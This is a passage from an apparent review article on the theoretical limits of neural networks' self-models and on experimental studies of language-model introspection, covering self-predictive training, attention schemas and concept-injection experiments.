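Here *X* could be the state, *Y* the self-model and *Z* a later conclusion based on the self-model. If the values of units 4 and 5 never reached the model units, no amount of processing of the model units can recover them, no matter how many layers or tokens are used.

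*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) combines this result with Fano's inequality. It considers a model that answers questions about a set of records using only a description of them in words. The model's minimum error rate depends on what the description left out, not on how good the model is. The paper states that no model can always be right if more than 1 bit is missing. The weak form of Fano's inequality needs that 1-bit threshold, but in fact no model can always be right if any information about the answer is missing.

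Reflection can still be useful. An observer who knows that units 1 and 2 are on and unit 3 is off can work out that there is a 75% chance that most of the five units are on. This puts the existing information into a form that answers the question, without adding any information about the state.

The inequality also stops applying if the network looks at its state again. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* accepts the equivalent point about records, that a model can be given the records themselves, but argues that the model will still interpret them using habits learned from prose. In a transformer, later tokens can use attention to retrieve stored keys and values that an earlier report left out. They can retrieve only information the network has kept, which excludes, for instance, the final vector at an earlier position.

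### Gaps that go unnoticed

A self-model that leaves something out may also leave out the fact that anything is missing. For example, the pattern "on, on, off" in three model units does not show that two other working units exist.

This kind of omission is central to Metzinger's theory of consciousness. He proposes that the brain builds a model of the whole organism, and that people experience this model as a self because they cannot recognise it as a model. He calls a conscious representation transparent if attention cannot reach the earlier stages of processing that produced it. For example, a person seeing a book experiences the book, not the brain process that represents it. Transparency is a matter of degree. Bodily sensations are usually transparent, while deliberate thoughts are more opaque, which means people experience them as representations that could be wrong.

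In this sense, a transparent experience only seems direct, and can be mistaken. Metzinger (2018), in *Dretske on transparency*, distinguishes transparency from the idea that people cannot be wrong about their own minds, which he thinks clinical evidence refutes. Patients with Anton-Babinski syndrome are blind because of damage to the visual cortex, but they consistently deny being blind and describe visual experiences they don't have.

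Metzinger also suggests that transparency evolved to prevent a regress. A system that modelled itself modelling itself, and so on, would soon run out of resources, and treating the self-model as real ends the series. This may work, but a system can also stop after a certain number of levels, or represent its self-model as only a model without describing it further. The regress therefore does not show that self-models have to be transparent.

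The novelist Scott Bakker's blind brain theory is more radical. According to the philosophy blog Conscious Entities (2012), the theory claims that only a trickle of the brain's information reaches consciousness, including very little about the brain's own processing. Bakker compares the limits of awareness to the edge of the visual field, which people do not see as an edge. Because people do not notice the gaps, the little information they have seems complete. He argues that this explains the apparent unity of consciousness and the sense of self, and he extends the argument to meaning, which he also considers an illusion. Conscious Entities (2015) reports his view that evolution would leave intelligent aliens in the same position.

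Conscious Entities raises several objections to Bakker's theory. Limited information can be good enough, as when a general commands an army without knowing every soldier's boot size. (A reader replied that wrong boots have lost battles, and that a general may not know which details matter.) The comparison with vision works less well for smell or touch, which have no edge like that of the visual field. If nothing is really about anything, the theory isn't either. Footnotes2Plato (2014), another philosophy blog, similarly calls the attempt to explain away first-person experience self-refuting.

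These last two objections are serious problems for Bakker's claims about meaning and experience, but they don't affect the narrower claim that a system can be unaware of gaps in its self-knowledge. The dispute over Metzinger's claim that selves do not exist doesn't affect it either. In that dispute, the philosopher Baker, for example, regards the first-person perspective as a challenge to any theory that explains everything in terms of natural science. The narrower claim doesn't need a theory of consciousness. Metzinger's concept of transparency applies only to conscious states, but any network could have a self-model that lacks information about its own gaps.

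### What a system can know about its gaps

Neither theory shows that gaps must go unnoticed. In the eight-unit network, the model units do not copy units 4 and 5, and this omission is part of the fixed structure. A larger network could store that fact in its weights and report a 50% probability that unit 4 is on. It would then be calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 50% probability happen half the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

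The same is possible when errors differ in size. In the reverse water-filling example, the average squared errors are 1, 1, 1 and 0.25 whatever the current state, so a system could report a typical error of 1 for the first three components and 0.5 for the last. The system cannot determine the actual error in its current description from the description alone. If it could, it could correct the description, which would then contain more than 3 bits of information.

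A report can be calibrated without being informative. A network that gave every working unit a 50% chance of being on would be perfectly calibrated, even if it copied none of them. A network's probabilities can also become outdated. If new inputs turn unit 4 on 90% of the time, independently of the copied units, nothing in the self-model will reveal the change, and the network will keep reporting 50%. A researcher who records unit 4 directly can discover the error and retrain the network to report 90%.

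## What happens to networks trained to predict their own activations?

Instead of correcting a network's self-reports afterwards, developers can reward accurate self-prediction throughout training. The classifiers of Premakumar and colleagues learned this way. Each training step had five parts:

1. The network processed a batch of examples in an ordinary forward pass.
2. The software saved the activations of a chosen hidden layer as the target.
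3. The last layer output a classification and an estimate of each saved activation.
4. The software combined the errors on both tasks into one number, the loss.
5. It then changed all the network's weights slightly in the direction that reduced the loss.

The loss was

*L* = *w*₁*C* + (*w*₂/*n*) Σ (*âᵢ* − *aᵢ*)²,

where *C* is the classification error, *aᵢ* are the *n* saved activations and *âᵢ* are the estimates. The number *w*₂, the self-modelling weight, sets how much self-prediction counts.

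Unlike the correct label of an image, the saved activations change during training because they depend on the network's weights, as the estimates do. Training can therefore reduce the self-prediction error either by improving the estimates or by making the activations easier to predict.

Suppose a hidden unit has the value 0 for half of the images and 4 for the other half, and the network always estimates 2, so the squared error is 4. The network could reduce the error to zero by learning to tell the two cases apart. It could also keep the same estimate and move the unit's values to 1.5 and 2.5, which reduces the error to 0.25. The next layer can still amplify the difference and use it. If the unit's value is always 2, the error is zero, but the unit carries no information about the image.

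### Representational collapse

Researchers call this extreme outcome representational collapse. It is a known danger in self-predictive learning, a family of methods in which a network learns by predicting its own later activations. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an agent that represents each situation *x* by a vector Φ(*x*). A predictor *P* tries to calculate the next vector from the current one, with the error

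‖*P*(Φ(*xₜ*)) − Φ(*xₜ*₊₁)‖².

If Φ gives the same vector for every situation, *P* can reach zero error by repeating it. Nothing in this formula refers to the outside world. An agent that learns to predict rewards does not have this problem, because the rewards come from its environment.

Collapse can also be gradual. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, trained networks to match a learned vector for each image with a learned vector for its label. Because both vectors were learned, the network could reduce the error by moving them all to the same point. On both MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), accuracy on the training images rose quickly and then fell, while the training error kept decreasing.

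In their mathematical model, the cause is a small share of examples that the network cannot classify consistently. These examples pull the vectors for different labels towards each other. Without these examples, the vectors stay apart.

### How to prevent collapse

One remedy is a stop-gradient, which treats the target as a fixed number when calculating how to change the weights. If the prediction is 2 and the target is 4, ordinary training raises the prediction and lowers the target. With a stop-gradient, the weight changes are calculated only to raise the prediction, though the target may still change because it depends on some of the same weights.

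Tang and colleagues prove that this prevents collapse in a simplified linear setting if the predictor is always the best one for the current representation. The best linear predictor's errors are uncorrelated with its input, the current representation. Each change to the representation is therefore at right angles to the vectors that make it up, so the vectors can rotate together but cannot shrink or merge.

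The researchers checked this in 100 randomly generated environments, using two vectors that started at right angles to each other. When they removed the stop-gradient or added noise to the predictor, the vectors began to line up.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another remedy, which is to take the target from a separate copy of the network that changes slowly. Other methods push the representations of different inputs apart.

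Yao and colleagues point out that a stop-gradient changes the path that training takes but not the loss function, so the collapsed solution's loss is as low as before. With a stop-gradient, their MNIST network kept its high accuracy, although its loss no longer fell as low. They add that collapse can still occur occasionally, especially in long runs.

### Simpler classifiers

Premakumar and colleagues let training change both the estimates and the activations, because they wanted to know whether self-prediction makes networks simpler. Their 2024 experiments covered three tasks, with ten runs for each setting:

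| Task | Network | Activations predicted | Self-modelling weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | One hidden layer of 64, 128, 256 or 512 units | The hidden layer | 1 to 50 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ResNet-18, a standard image network, with an extra layer of 2,000 units | The extra layer and its input | 0.5 to 2 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | One hidden layer of 128 units | The hidden layer | 100 or 500 |

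The researchers removed the extra outputs, so that all the networks for a task had the same structure, and then measured simplicity in two ways. The first was the spread of the weights in the last layer. If many of these weights are close to zero, some units have almost no effect on the network's output.

The second was the local learning coefficient, which indicates how many weights effectively matter near the solution found by training. Suppose a network has two weights, and moving them by *x* and *y* from their trained values raises the loss by *x*² + *y*². The changes that raise the loss by less than a small amount *ε* form a disc whose area is proportional to *ε*. If only the first weight matters, the loss rises by *x*², and these changes form a strip whose width is proportional to *ε* to the power of ½. The coefficient is the exponent, which is 1 in the first case and ½ in the second.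 A lower coefficient means the weights can change more without harming performance.

Self-prediction narrowed the spread of the networks' weights and lowered the coefficient in all three tasks. Placing more emphasis on self-prediction during training generally lowered the coefficient further. Accuracy changed little in most settings and rose slightly on the film reviews.

The exceptions were the MNIST networks with 64 and 128 hidden units, which often failed to learn the digits at self-modelling weights of 20 and 50. The researchers could not obtain meaningful coefficients for these networks at those weights. Collapse would explain this, but giving any second task too much weight would also explain it.

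The narrower distribution of weights suggests that the networks did more than shrink their activations and amplify them again, since amplification would have required larger weights in the last layer. But the comparison networks had no second task, so the experiments do not show whether predicting something else would have simplified the networks just as much.

Training the MNIST networks to predict themselves tends to make them simpler, but the task doesn't require it. Their last layer receives the hidden activations as input, so it could copy each one with a weight of 1 and make no errors.

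### How far can simplification go?

These results show that training can narrow the gap between a network and its self-model both by improving the self-model and by reducing the number of states it has to distinguish. If training made the rest of the network redundant enough, even a small self-model could be complete, as in the eight-unit network. But redundancy leaves the network with fewer activation patterns for its own task.

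The task therefore limits how simple a network can become. A digit classifier needs at least ten distinguishable patterns, or log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so a network with hundreds of hidden units can become much simpler. A language model needs many more distinguishable patterns to continue different texts correctly.

In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers together with a small network that predicts the transformer's next final-layer vector from the current one and the next token.

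In one experiment, transformers learned from taxi routes through Manhattan. Their final-layer vectors had 384 numbers, but with ordinary training they varied in only about 160 independent directions, as measured by effective rank. Self-prediction reduced this to about 53 and raised the share of valid routes between new pairs of places from 97.0% to 98.7%.

The effect on general text was smaller. For models with 1.3 billion weights, self-prediction raised the average benchmark score from 58.8% to 59.2% in the better of two versions, but made the models slightly worse at predicting the next token.

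Teoh and colleagues note that the main task already guards against collapse, because a constant vector could not predict different tokens. They used a stop-gradient anyway because it gave better results. Without it, the self-prediction error on a set of short stories was slightly lower, but the vectors contained less usable information about later words. A lower self-prediction error therefore does not always mean a better self-model. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) adopts the same method, including the stop-gradient.

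The small network also provides the shortcut a forecast needs to arrive before the result. It can run several times in a row to draft a series of tokens, which the transformer checks in a single pass. On Wikipedia text, an average of 4.6 drafted tokens per round passed the check, and generation was 3.2 times as fast.

However, the shortcut covers only a small part of the internal state. The model has 22 layers, and the small network predicts the 2,048 numbers that the last one outputs. It does not predict the activations inside the other layers or the stored keys and values.

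### Attention schemas

A self-model might be useful because it leaves so much out. This idea is central to attention schema theory, neuroscientist Michael Graziano's explanation of awareness. According to the theory, the brain uses a simplified model of its own attention, the attention schema, to predict and control what it attends to.

*Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) explains the theory's second claim, that people also rely on this model when they say they are aware of something. The model leaves out the physical machinery of attention, which would explain why people describe awareness as private and non-physical. The paper objects that even if such a model helps control attention, that does not explain why the model's contents should lead to reports of awareness.

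Tests in artificial networks mostly concern the first claim. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (*Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, 2024) cite several earlier studies in which agents controlled a moving spotlight of visual attention better when they had an attention schema. Their own experiments used transformers that sorted images into two classes, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Some of the networks also learned to predict their own attention, and this task counted for 5% of the training loss.

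The researchers then trained each network to distinguish another network's real attention patterns from scrambled ones. Guessing would be right half the time.

| | Judge has a schema | Judge has no schema |
|---|---|---|
| Judged network has a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Judged network has no schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

A schema made a network somewhat better at judging others and much easier for others to judge. Farrell and colleagues suggest that self-prediction makes attention more regular. But the schema networks also had components that switched off some of their attention scores, and the patterns sent to the judges included these changes. Scrambling may be easier to detect in such patterns, which could also explain why the schema networks were much easier to judge.

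Schemas also helped pairs of networks colour an image together. Each pair earned points for colouring new pixels and lost points when both networks chose the same ones. The average reward was 2.04 when both networks had a schema, 1.91 when one did and 1.76 when neither did. But schemas did not improve image classification or the ability to learn a second classification task after the first.

*Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) reports better image classification and faster learning with a different design. Its module compresses a transformer's attention scores into a limited set of learned codes, reconstructs the scores from the codes, and adds the reconstruction to the original scores. This changes the attention in every forward pass, so the gains might come from that change rather than from having a model of attention.

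In both designs, the self-model covers attention and leaves out most other activations.

### Self-prediction in a survival game

A network can also learn to predict itself without using the predictions. Xie (2026), in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, trained small agents to find food and avoid predators in a simulated world. Each agent had three groups of 32 units, and each group changed at a different speed. A self-model compressed the 96 activations to 16 numbers and used these to predict all 96 activations five steps later. Other modules estimated the agent's confidence, its surprise and how much was happening.

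At first, the agent received the monitoring signals as extra inputs that it could ignore, and they brought no significant benefit. The confidence signal hardly varied, and changing it artificially had almost no effect on the agent's choices. The signals were a delayed and less detailed version of information the agent already had.

Xie then integrated the signals into the agent's decisions. Low confidence made it explore more, surprise triggered communication between the three groups, and the part of the agent that chose actions received the predicted future state. The next table gives the average amount of food eaten per death in a changing world, over 20 runs of 50,000 steps:

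| Agent | Food per death |
|---|---|
| Self-monitoring as extra inputs | 0.90 |
| Integrated self-monitoring | 1.08 |
| No self-monitoring | 1.03 |
| No self-monitoring, but more units | 1.18 |

Integration outperformed the extra inputs by 0.62 standard deviations, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). It outperformed having no self-monitoring by only 0.15 standard deviations (*p* = 0.67), which could easily be chance. The agent with more units and no self-monitoring had the highest average. Integration may therefore only have undone the harm of training modules the agent did not use.

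In the terms used here, the first version barely had a self-model, because its predictions had little or no influence on what it did. The integrated version had one, but it was far from complete. It predicted 96 numbers, but its final step was linear, so those predictions could vary in at most 16 independent directions. Each group of units also kept a running average of its 32 activations and a 32-by-32 table of recent associations. The self-model predicted none of these values, which total 3,168 across all the groups.

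### Learning from interventions

The self-models described so far predict activations that occur in normal operation. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, instead tested whether a system can learn what would happen if parts of it stopped working. The system had 24 components with different roles, and the learning program had no information about those roles. The program switched off each component in turn, then some pairs, and measured how much the output changed on average. It learned from these results to predict the effect of switching off pairs it had not tried.

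The program's average error on untested pairs fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148 as the number of tested pairs rose from 4 to 56, out of 276 possible pairs. When Tomaszewski shuffled the results among the tested pairs before training, the error was about five times as high, so the program had learned more than the typical size of an effect.

The program learned to identify many redundant pairs of components but did not reliably identify synergistic pairs. In a redundant pair, either component can perform the function alone, so only switching off both has an effect. In a synergistic pair, the components work only together, so switching off either one does as much damage as switching off both.

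Tomaszewski also had the program choose which of six pairs of components to switch off to cause the least damage. On a scale from 0 for the best choice to 1 for the worst, its choices averaged 0.26, compared with 0.38 for random choices. Choosing by adding up the measured effects of the two single components gave 0.29, which was not significantly worse than the program. The program was far better than this rule when redundancy mattered (0.01 against 0.33), but far worse for ordinary pairs (0.21 against 0.01).

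This predictor is a set of decision trees separate from the network it describes, so it is a self-model only if one counts both as parts of the same system. It also predicts only the average effect of each intervention, so it contains information about how the network works but none about the network's activations at a particular moment.

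## Do these limits explain the errors in language models' self-reports?

Researchers can also use interventions to test a language model's self-reports. They alter some of the model's activations, keep the text the same, and ask the model what changed. They know the correct answer because they made the change, whereas they rarely know it when a model describes its ordinary processing.

These experiments can show whether a lack of capacity caused an error. The counting argument explains a wrong report only if the information is missing from the part of the network that produces the report. If a linear probe can read the fact from the activations at the position where the model answers, and the answer fits into one token, then a wrong answer must have another cause.

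A probe's failure proves less, because the information may be absent or may be present in a form that a simple classifier cannot read. A probe also has an advantage over the model because researchers train it on examples with the correct answers.

### Information that models do not report

Rubin and colleagues' nine-sentence experiment meets both conditions. They added a vector four times as long as a typical activation vector to every word of one sentence. Early in training, their probe almost always located that sentence, while Olmo 3 32B did no better than chance. The probe read the activations after the 25th of 64 blocks, so the model had 39 blocks left to use the same information.

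In the released model, the probe was about 10 percentage points more accurate than the model when the researchers added the vector after the first block, and 45 points more accurate when they added it after the seventh. The probe's accuracy fell to 83.1% when the vector was added after the seventh block, so some of the model's extra errors may be because the information had become harder to read. But the model's accuracy fell much further than the probe's.

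The change leaves a trace even in an untrained network. With Olmo's initial weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the labels it learned from. In three other networks with random weights, they left out the instructions and the question and added a stronger vector. A probe still located the altered sentence 31.5% of the time just after the list, and 21.5% of the time after 256 more tokens. Attention carries the disturbance forward whatever the weights are, and the trace disappeared when the researchers blocked attention to the altered words.

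A model can therefore locate the change just by learning to read a trace that the architecture produces anyway. Rubin and colleagues conclude that success on this task does not necessarily mean the model has broader access to its own computation.

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) found a wider gap in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights. Ferrara altered part of the computation in some runs, left it alone in matching runs, and asked the models each time whether anything had changed. A model that could detect the change would score altered runs higher than unaltered ones in more than half of the pairs. The models did so in 50.07% of 11,216 pairs, counting ties as half.

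The two models that Ferrara probed contained the information needed to detect the alteration. A linear probe detected it with 95.8% accuracy in one and 75.0% in the other, and made no errors on new examples at the last layer before the answer. A model that Ferrara fine-tuned for the task classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs correctly, even though its training had not included alterations in those directions. The other models' failures therefore seem to result from a lack of training.

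One model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but reported lower confidence after a real alteration, so some of the information still reached its output. Its confidence scores ranked 64.7% of pairs correctly.

### How a disturbance becomes a report

Other models do better, and researchers have begun to work out how. Lindsey introduced a method called concept injection. He obtained a vector for a word such as "bread" by recording a model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network, and added the vector to its residual stream while asking whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before naming the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the concept from its own words.

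With the best injection layer and strength, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials and gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". The vector had affected the model's choice of words without producing a correct report.

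Lindsey also tested whether a model consults its earlier activations when nobody mentions injections. He inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, and the model called it an accident. When he also injected the "bread" vector into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its report depended on those activations, which were misleading because Lindsey had altered them.

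*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces detection in Gemma 3 27B to a two-stage process. Hundreds of thousands of features, called evidence carriers, each respond weakly to disturbances in particular directions. Together they suppress a smaller set of features, called gates, which otherwise push the model towards answering "No". When the researchers restored the gates to their undisturbed values during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' disturbed values into a run without an injection made the model report an injection up to 25.1% of the time.

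This mechanism develops late in training. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In a version of Olmo, the ability to tell the difference appeared only with preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. Training on examples of good answers alone did not produce it.

The researchers also improved detection without enlarging the network. Models learn in post-training to refuse some requests and to deny having thoughts. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusals raised detection of weaker injections from 10.8% to 63.8%, although false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector to one layer raised detection by 75 percentage points for concepts absent from its training, with no false alarms. This vector adds no units to the network, so most of the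 network's earlier failures to detect injections did not come from a lack of capacity.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked models to locate an injected concept instead of answering a yes-or-no question. They marked ten tokens in a prompt, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and took the model's first output token as its answer. Three models with 4 to 12 billion weights named the right position in 44% to 66% of injected trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. The researchers tested only concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, which may partly explain why the results are so much better than Ferrara's.

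An attention layer has many heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. Zou and colleagues found 32 "gate heads" in each model that influence whether the model reports a change, and one or two "router heads" that influence which position it names. They then combined gate-head outputs from an injection at one position with router-head outputs from an injection at another. The models named the position used for the router-head outputs in 38% to 40% of trials and the position used for the gate-head outputs in 3% to 5%.

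When the researchers restored the gate heads to their undisturbed values, the models mostly answered "none", even though the router heads still carried the location. In these trials, the network contained the right answer, but another part of it kept that answer out of the report.

The models' accuracy in locating a concept depended less on the size of the disturbance than on how strongly the gate heads' queries responded to it. Concepts that the models located more accurately changed the keys in these heads only 1.1 to 1.2 times as much as other concepts did, but the queries responded to those changes 1.2 to 1.8 times as strongly.

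### Detecting a change without knowing what changed

A model may detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen detected up to 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer, but never named more than 13.9% of the concepts correctly. "Apple" made up 74.8% of its wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess.

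Several results suggest that detection and naming are separate processes. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to answer, detection hardly changed, but for injections at later layers, Qwen mentioned the concept much less often. Wrong names appeared about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones could take more than 40. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the model first detects a disturbance and then guesses its content, and that continued injection sometimes pushes it towards the right word.

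The gates in Gemma suggest how this could happen. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these all act on the same gates. A suppressed gate therefore signals to later layers that something is unusual, but the gates alone don't identify the concept.

But the concept is still present elsewhere in the network. Naming one of 821 equally likely concepts takes 9.7 bits, which fits into a single token. When the researchers in the Gemma study started the model's answer with a sentence saying that it had detected a thought, Gemma named the concept about 58% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald also cite a study in which the stored keys and values still distinguished the injected concept after the injection had stopped. So no counting limit forces a model to answer "apple". The model fills a gap, as a network does when it guesses the values its self-model leaves out, but here the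 missing information is within the same network.

Models can also report disturbances that have no content to name. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), researchers added random noise to a model's activations or switched some of them off at random. Most models reported a disturbance at least 95.9% of the time under the strongest noise, while no model reported one more than 12.6% of the time when there was none.

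Yes-or-no answers are weak evidence because altering a model's internal state can make it more likely to say yes to any question. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that this effect explained all of the apparent detection in Llama 3.1 8B. Yet the same model could locate an altered sentence among ten with up to 88% accuracy and compare the strengths of two alterations with 83% accuracy. It could do this only when the alteration was in an early layer.

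Lindsey checked for a general bias toward answering yes by asking unrelated questions during injections, and found no increase in yes answers. Lederman and Mahowald used control questions closer to the original. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At the layers where it did distinguish the two, it still claimed in up to 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands. It detected real injections more often than this, so bias does not explain the whole effect, but bias does make the raw detection rates hard to interpret.

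### Introspection or anomaly detection?

Singh and colleagues question whether such results show introspection. They first examined experiments in which a model sees sentences with labels derived from its own activations and has to label new ones. Simple classifiers that received only the input vectors, before any layer had processed them, matched or exceeded the models' accuracy, so the task may not require access to the activations.

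They then derived labels from an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to what the sentences meant. The models did little better than if they had always chosen the more common label. A linear classifier can read these labels from the activations by design, so the network contains the information, although it may not reach the position where the model answers.

Singh and colleagues' second objection is that a model could pass Lindsey's concept injection test by detecting anything unusual in its activations, since an injection makes them unusual. To test this, they added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts. The models also failed to distinguish injections from manipulated prompts when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer.

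Zou and colleagues reply that anomaly detection can itself be introspective, provided the report depends on the internal change, does not rely on earlier output, and is more than a direct translation of the change into words. Their controls rule out two simpler explanations for their results. When the concept's name appeared in the text without an injection, the models rarely named its position, and with random vectors of the same length, their accuracy was below chance.

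*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* adds that detection does not depend on a single direction that makes the model say yes. If it did, a vector and its opposite could never both cause detection. The researchers tested the difference vectors between pairs of easily detected concepts, and in 23.3% of pairs, both the vector and its opposite caused detection.

These replies show that detection involves more than a bias towards answering yes, but they don't show that the models represent their own states as their own. Singh and colleagues point out that a rule which prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some size would also give accurate reports. They do not claim that models lack introspection, and they expect that training could teach models to tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. The models' failure here does not come from a limit on self-knowledge, because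 the manipulative prompt was visible to them and gave them the information they needed to recognise it.

### Missing training, missing access and real limits

Some errors occur because the information is in a part of the network where the model can't use it for self-reports. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* describes models that learned to make choices, such as which washing machine to buy, for fictional characters with hidden preferences. The models were never trained to describe these preferences. At one point in training, Qwen3-32B's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden preferences, but its descriptions of those preferences had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

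By then, the model relied on layers about five or six blocks earlier for the preferences. The researchers suggest the information had moved to where existing mechanisms for putting things into words could use it. An experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, supports this. Qwen3-14B described its preferences much better when the researchers trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when they trained all 40.

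A self-report can also be accurate without depending on the state it describes. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, fine-tuned models to report the activation of a single unit at a given token. On ordinary text, the reports correlated closely with the true values. But when the researchers replaced the activation with another value, the reports often didn't match the new value. The models had learned to estimate the activation from other signals that usually varied with it. Including replaced values in the training largely solved the problem.

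Before this training, the results were worst for units in late layers at early tokens. This fits the architecture, because attention can carry information from a unit to later positions only through the remaining blocks. No blocks remain after the last one, so changing a unit there at an early token in the prompt leaves every activation at later positions the same. The model must therefore give the same answer with and without the change.

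Breuer's theorem applies here because two different states of the whole network leave the reporting part in the same state. A different architecture could make this unit readable but leave something else out.

Other facts are not in the activations at all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a study by Song and colleagues (2026) in which models were no better at judging their own sampling temperature than that of other models. The software applies the temperature after each forward pass, and the next pass receives only the chosen token, so the model has much the same evidence as an outsider who reads the text. Developers could remove this obstacle by giving the model the temperature as an input.

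There is not yet enough evidence to identify the cause of some failures. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* compares the probabilities that 21 open models assign to each of two sentences with the models' answers when asked which sentence is better English. If a model could introspect on its probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match the probabilities of a near-identical model, such as one with the same design but different random starting weights. The researchers found no such advantage for grammar or for choosing the next word. For grammar, the correlation between answers and probabilities was never above 0.25.

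Three explanations are possible:

- The models may not have been trying to report their probabilities, because the question was about English and not about them.
- They may have lacked access. A transformer computes the probability of each word after its last block, and later positions cannot read that result.
- They may have had the information without having learned to report it.

A probe at the position where the model answers could help separate the last two, but the study did not include one. The researchers also note that larger or closed models might give a different result.

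So far, none of the measured errors is good evidence of a theoretical limit on self-models. Most of the questions have answers of one to ten bits, and accuracy often improves with training, a single added vector or a change in where the network stores information. If a limit caused the errors, they would remain however researchers trained the network, and no probe could find the answer in the activations available to the reporting part. Alterations in the last block at early tokens should produce such errors. A model that reads its own forecast and then contradicts it would also make errors, according to the diagonal argument, but none of these experiments requires such a forecast.

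### Reading the activations from outside

The theorems on self-models do not apply in the same way to an external system that receives the network's activations, such as a probe or a second model. Breuer's theorem, for example, concerns only observers inside the system they observe, and a disk on which a researcher records the activations is outside the network.

The disk can also be as large as necessary. Even a residual stream far too large for the model to write out takes little space in a file. Running time is not an obstacle either, because the software can pause between layers while the reader works. Wolpert's results on second devices also allow an outsider to forecast an answer that the network itself would contradict, provided the network does not see the forecast.

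The same theorems apply to an outside tool that reads the network. The tool cannot completely predict itself, or the larger system that the two form if the network acts on the tool's findings. But a developer who wants to check one network does not need the tool to predict itself completely.

A model may still have a practical advantage in interpreting itself. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained several models to explain the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. They took a vector from its residual stream, fed it to another model in place of a token, and trained that model to describe the kind of text that produces the vector. They scored the descriptions in two ways. For individual features, a language model compared each description with a reference description. For whole activation vectors, which were not part of the training,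 they measured how well the description predicted where the vector would be active. Both scores are out of 100:

| Model that explains Llama 3.1 8B | Individual features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with aligned activations | 74.1 | 33.8 |

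The model explained its own activations better than Qwen or the much larger Llama did, but no better than its predecessor did. In the last row, Li and colleagues first trained a conversion between the model's activations and the larger Llama's, which removed much of Llama's disadvantage. A model seems to explain activations better when they come from a model that represents information similarly, whether or not it is the same model.

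Even when Llama explained itself in this experiment, the explanation came from a separate copy of the model. The researchers kept the original fixed and trained the copy, which received the vector as an input. The copy therefore did not have to describe its own state as that state changed.

The evidence on explanations of behaviour is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers help others predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones, do. The other explainers came from different model families, so similarity could account for this result too. In the changed-prompt experiments in *Would this change your answer?*, an outside model with the same training data did just as well as the model itself.

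Outside readers also make mistakes unrelated to these theorems. A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, and it may depend on details of the training examples. Rubin and colleagues tested probes on new lists of sentences in their networks with random weights and found accuracies of 21% to 29%. Accuracy fell to chance when they removed the numbers from the same lists. To find out whether a network uses the information a probe detects, researchers also have to alter the activations and see whether the network's behaviour changes.
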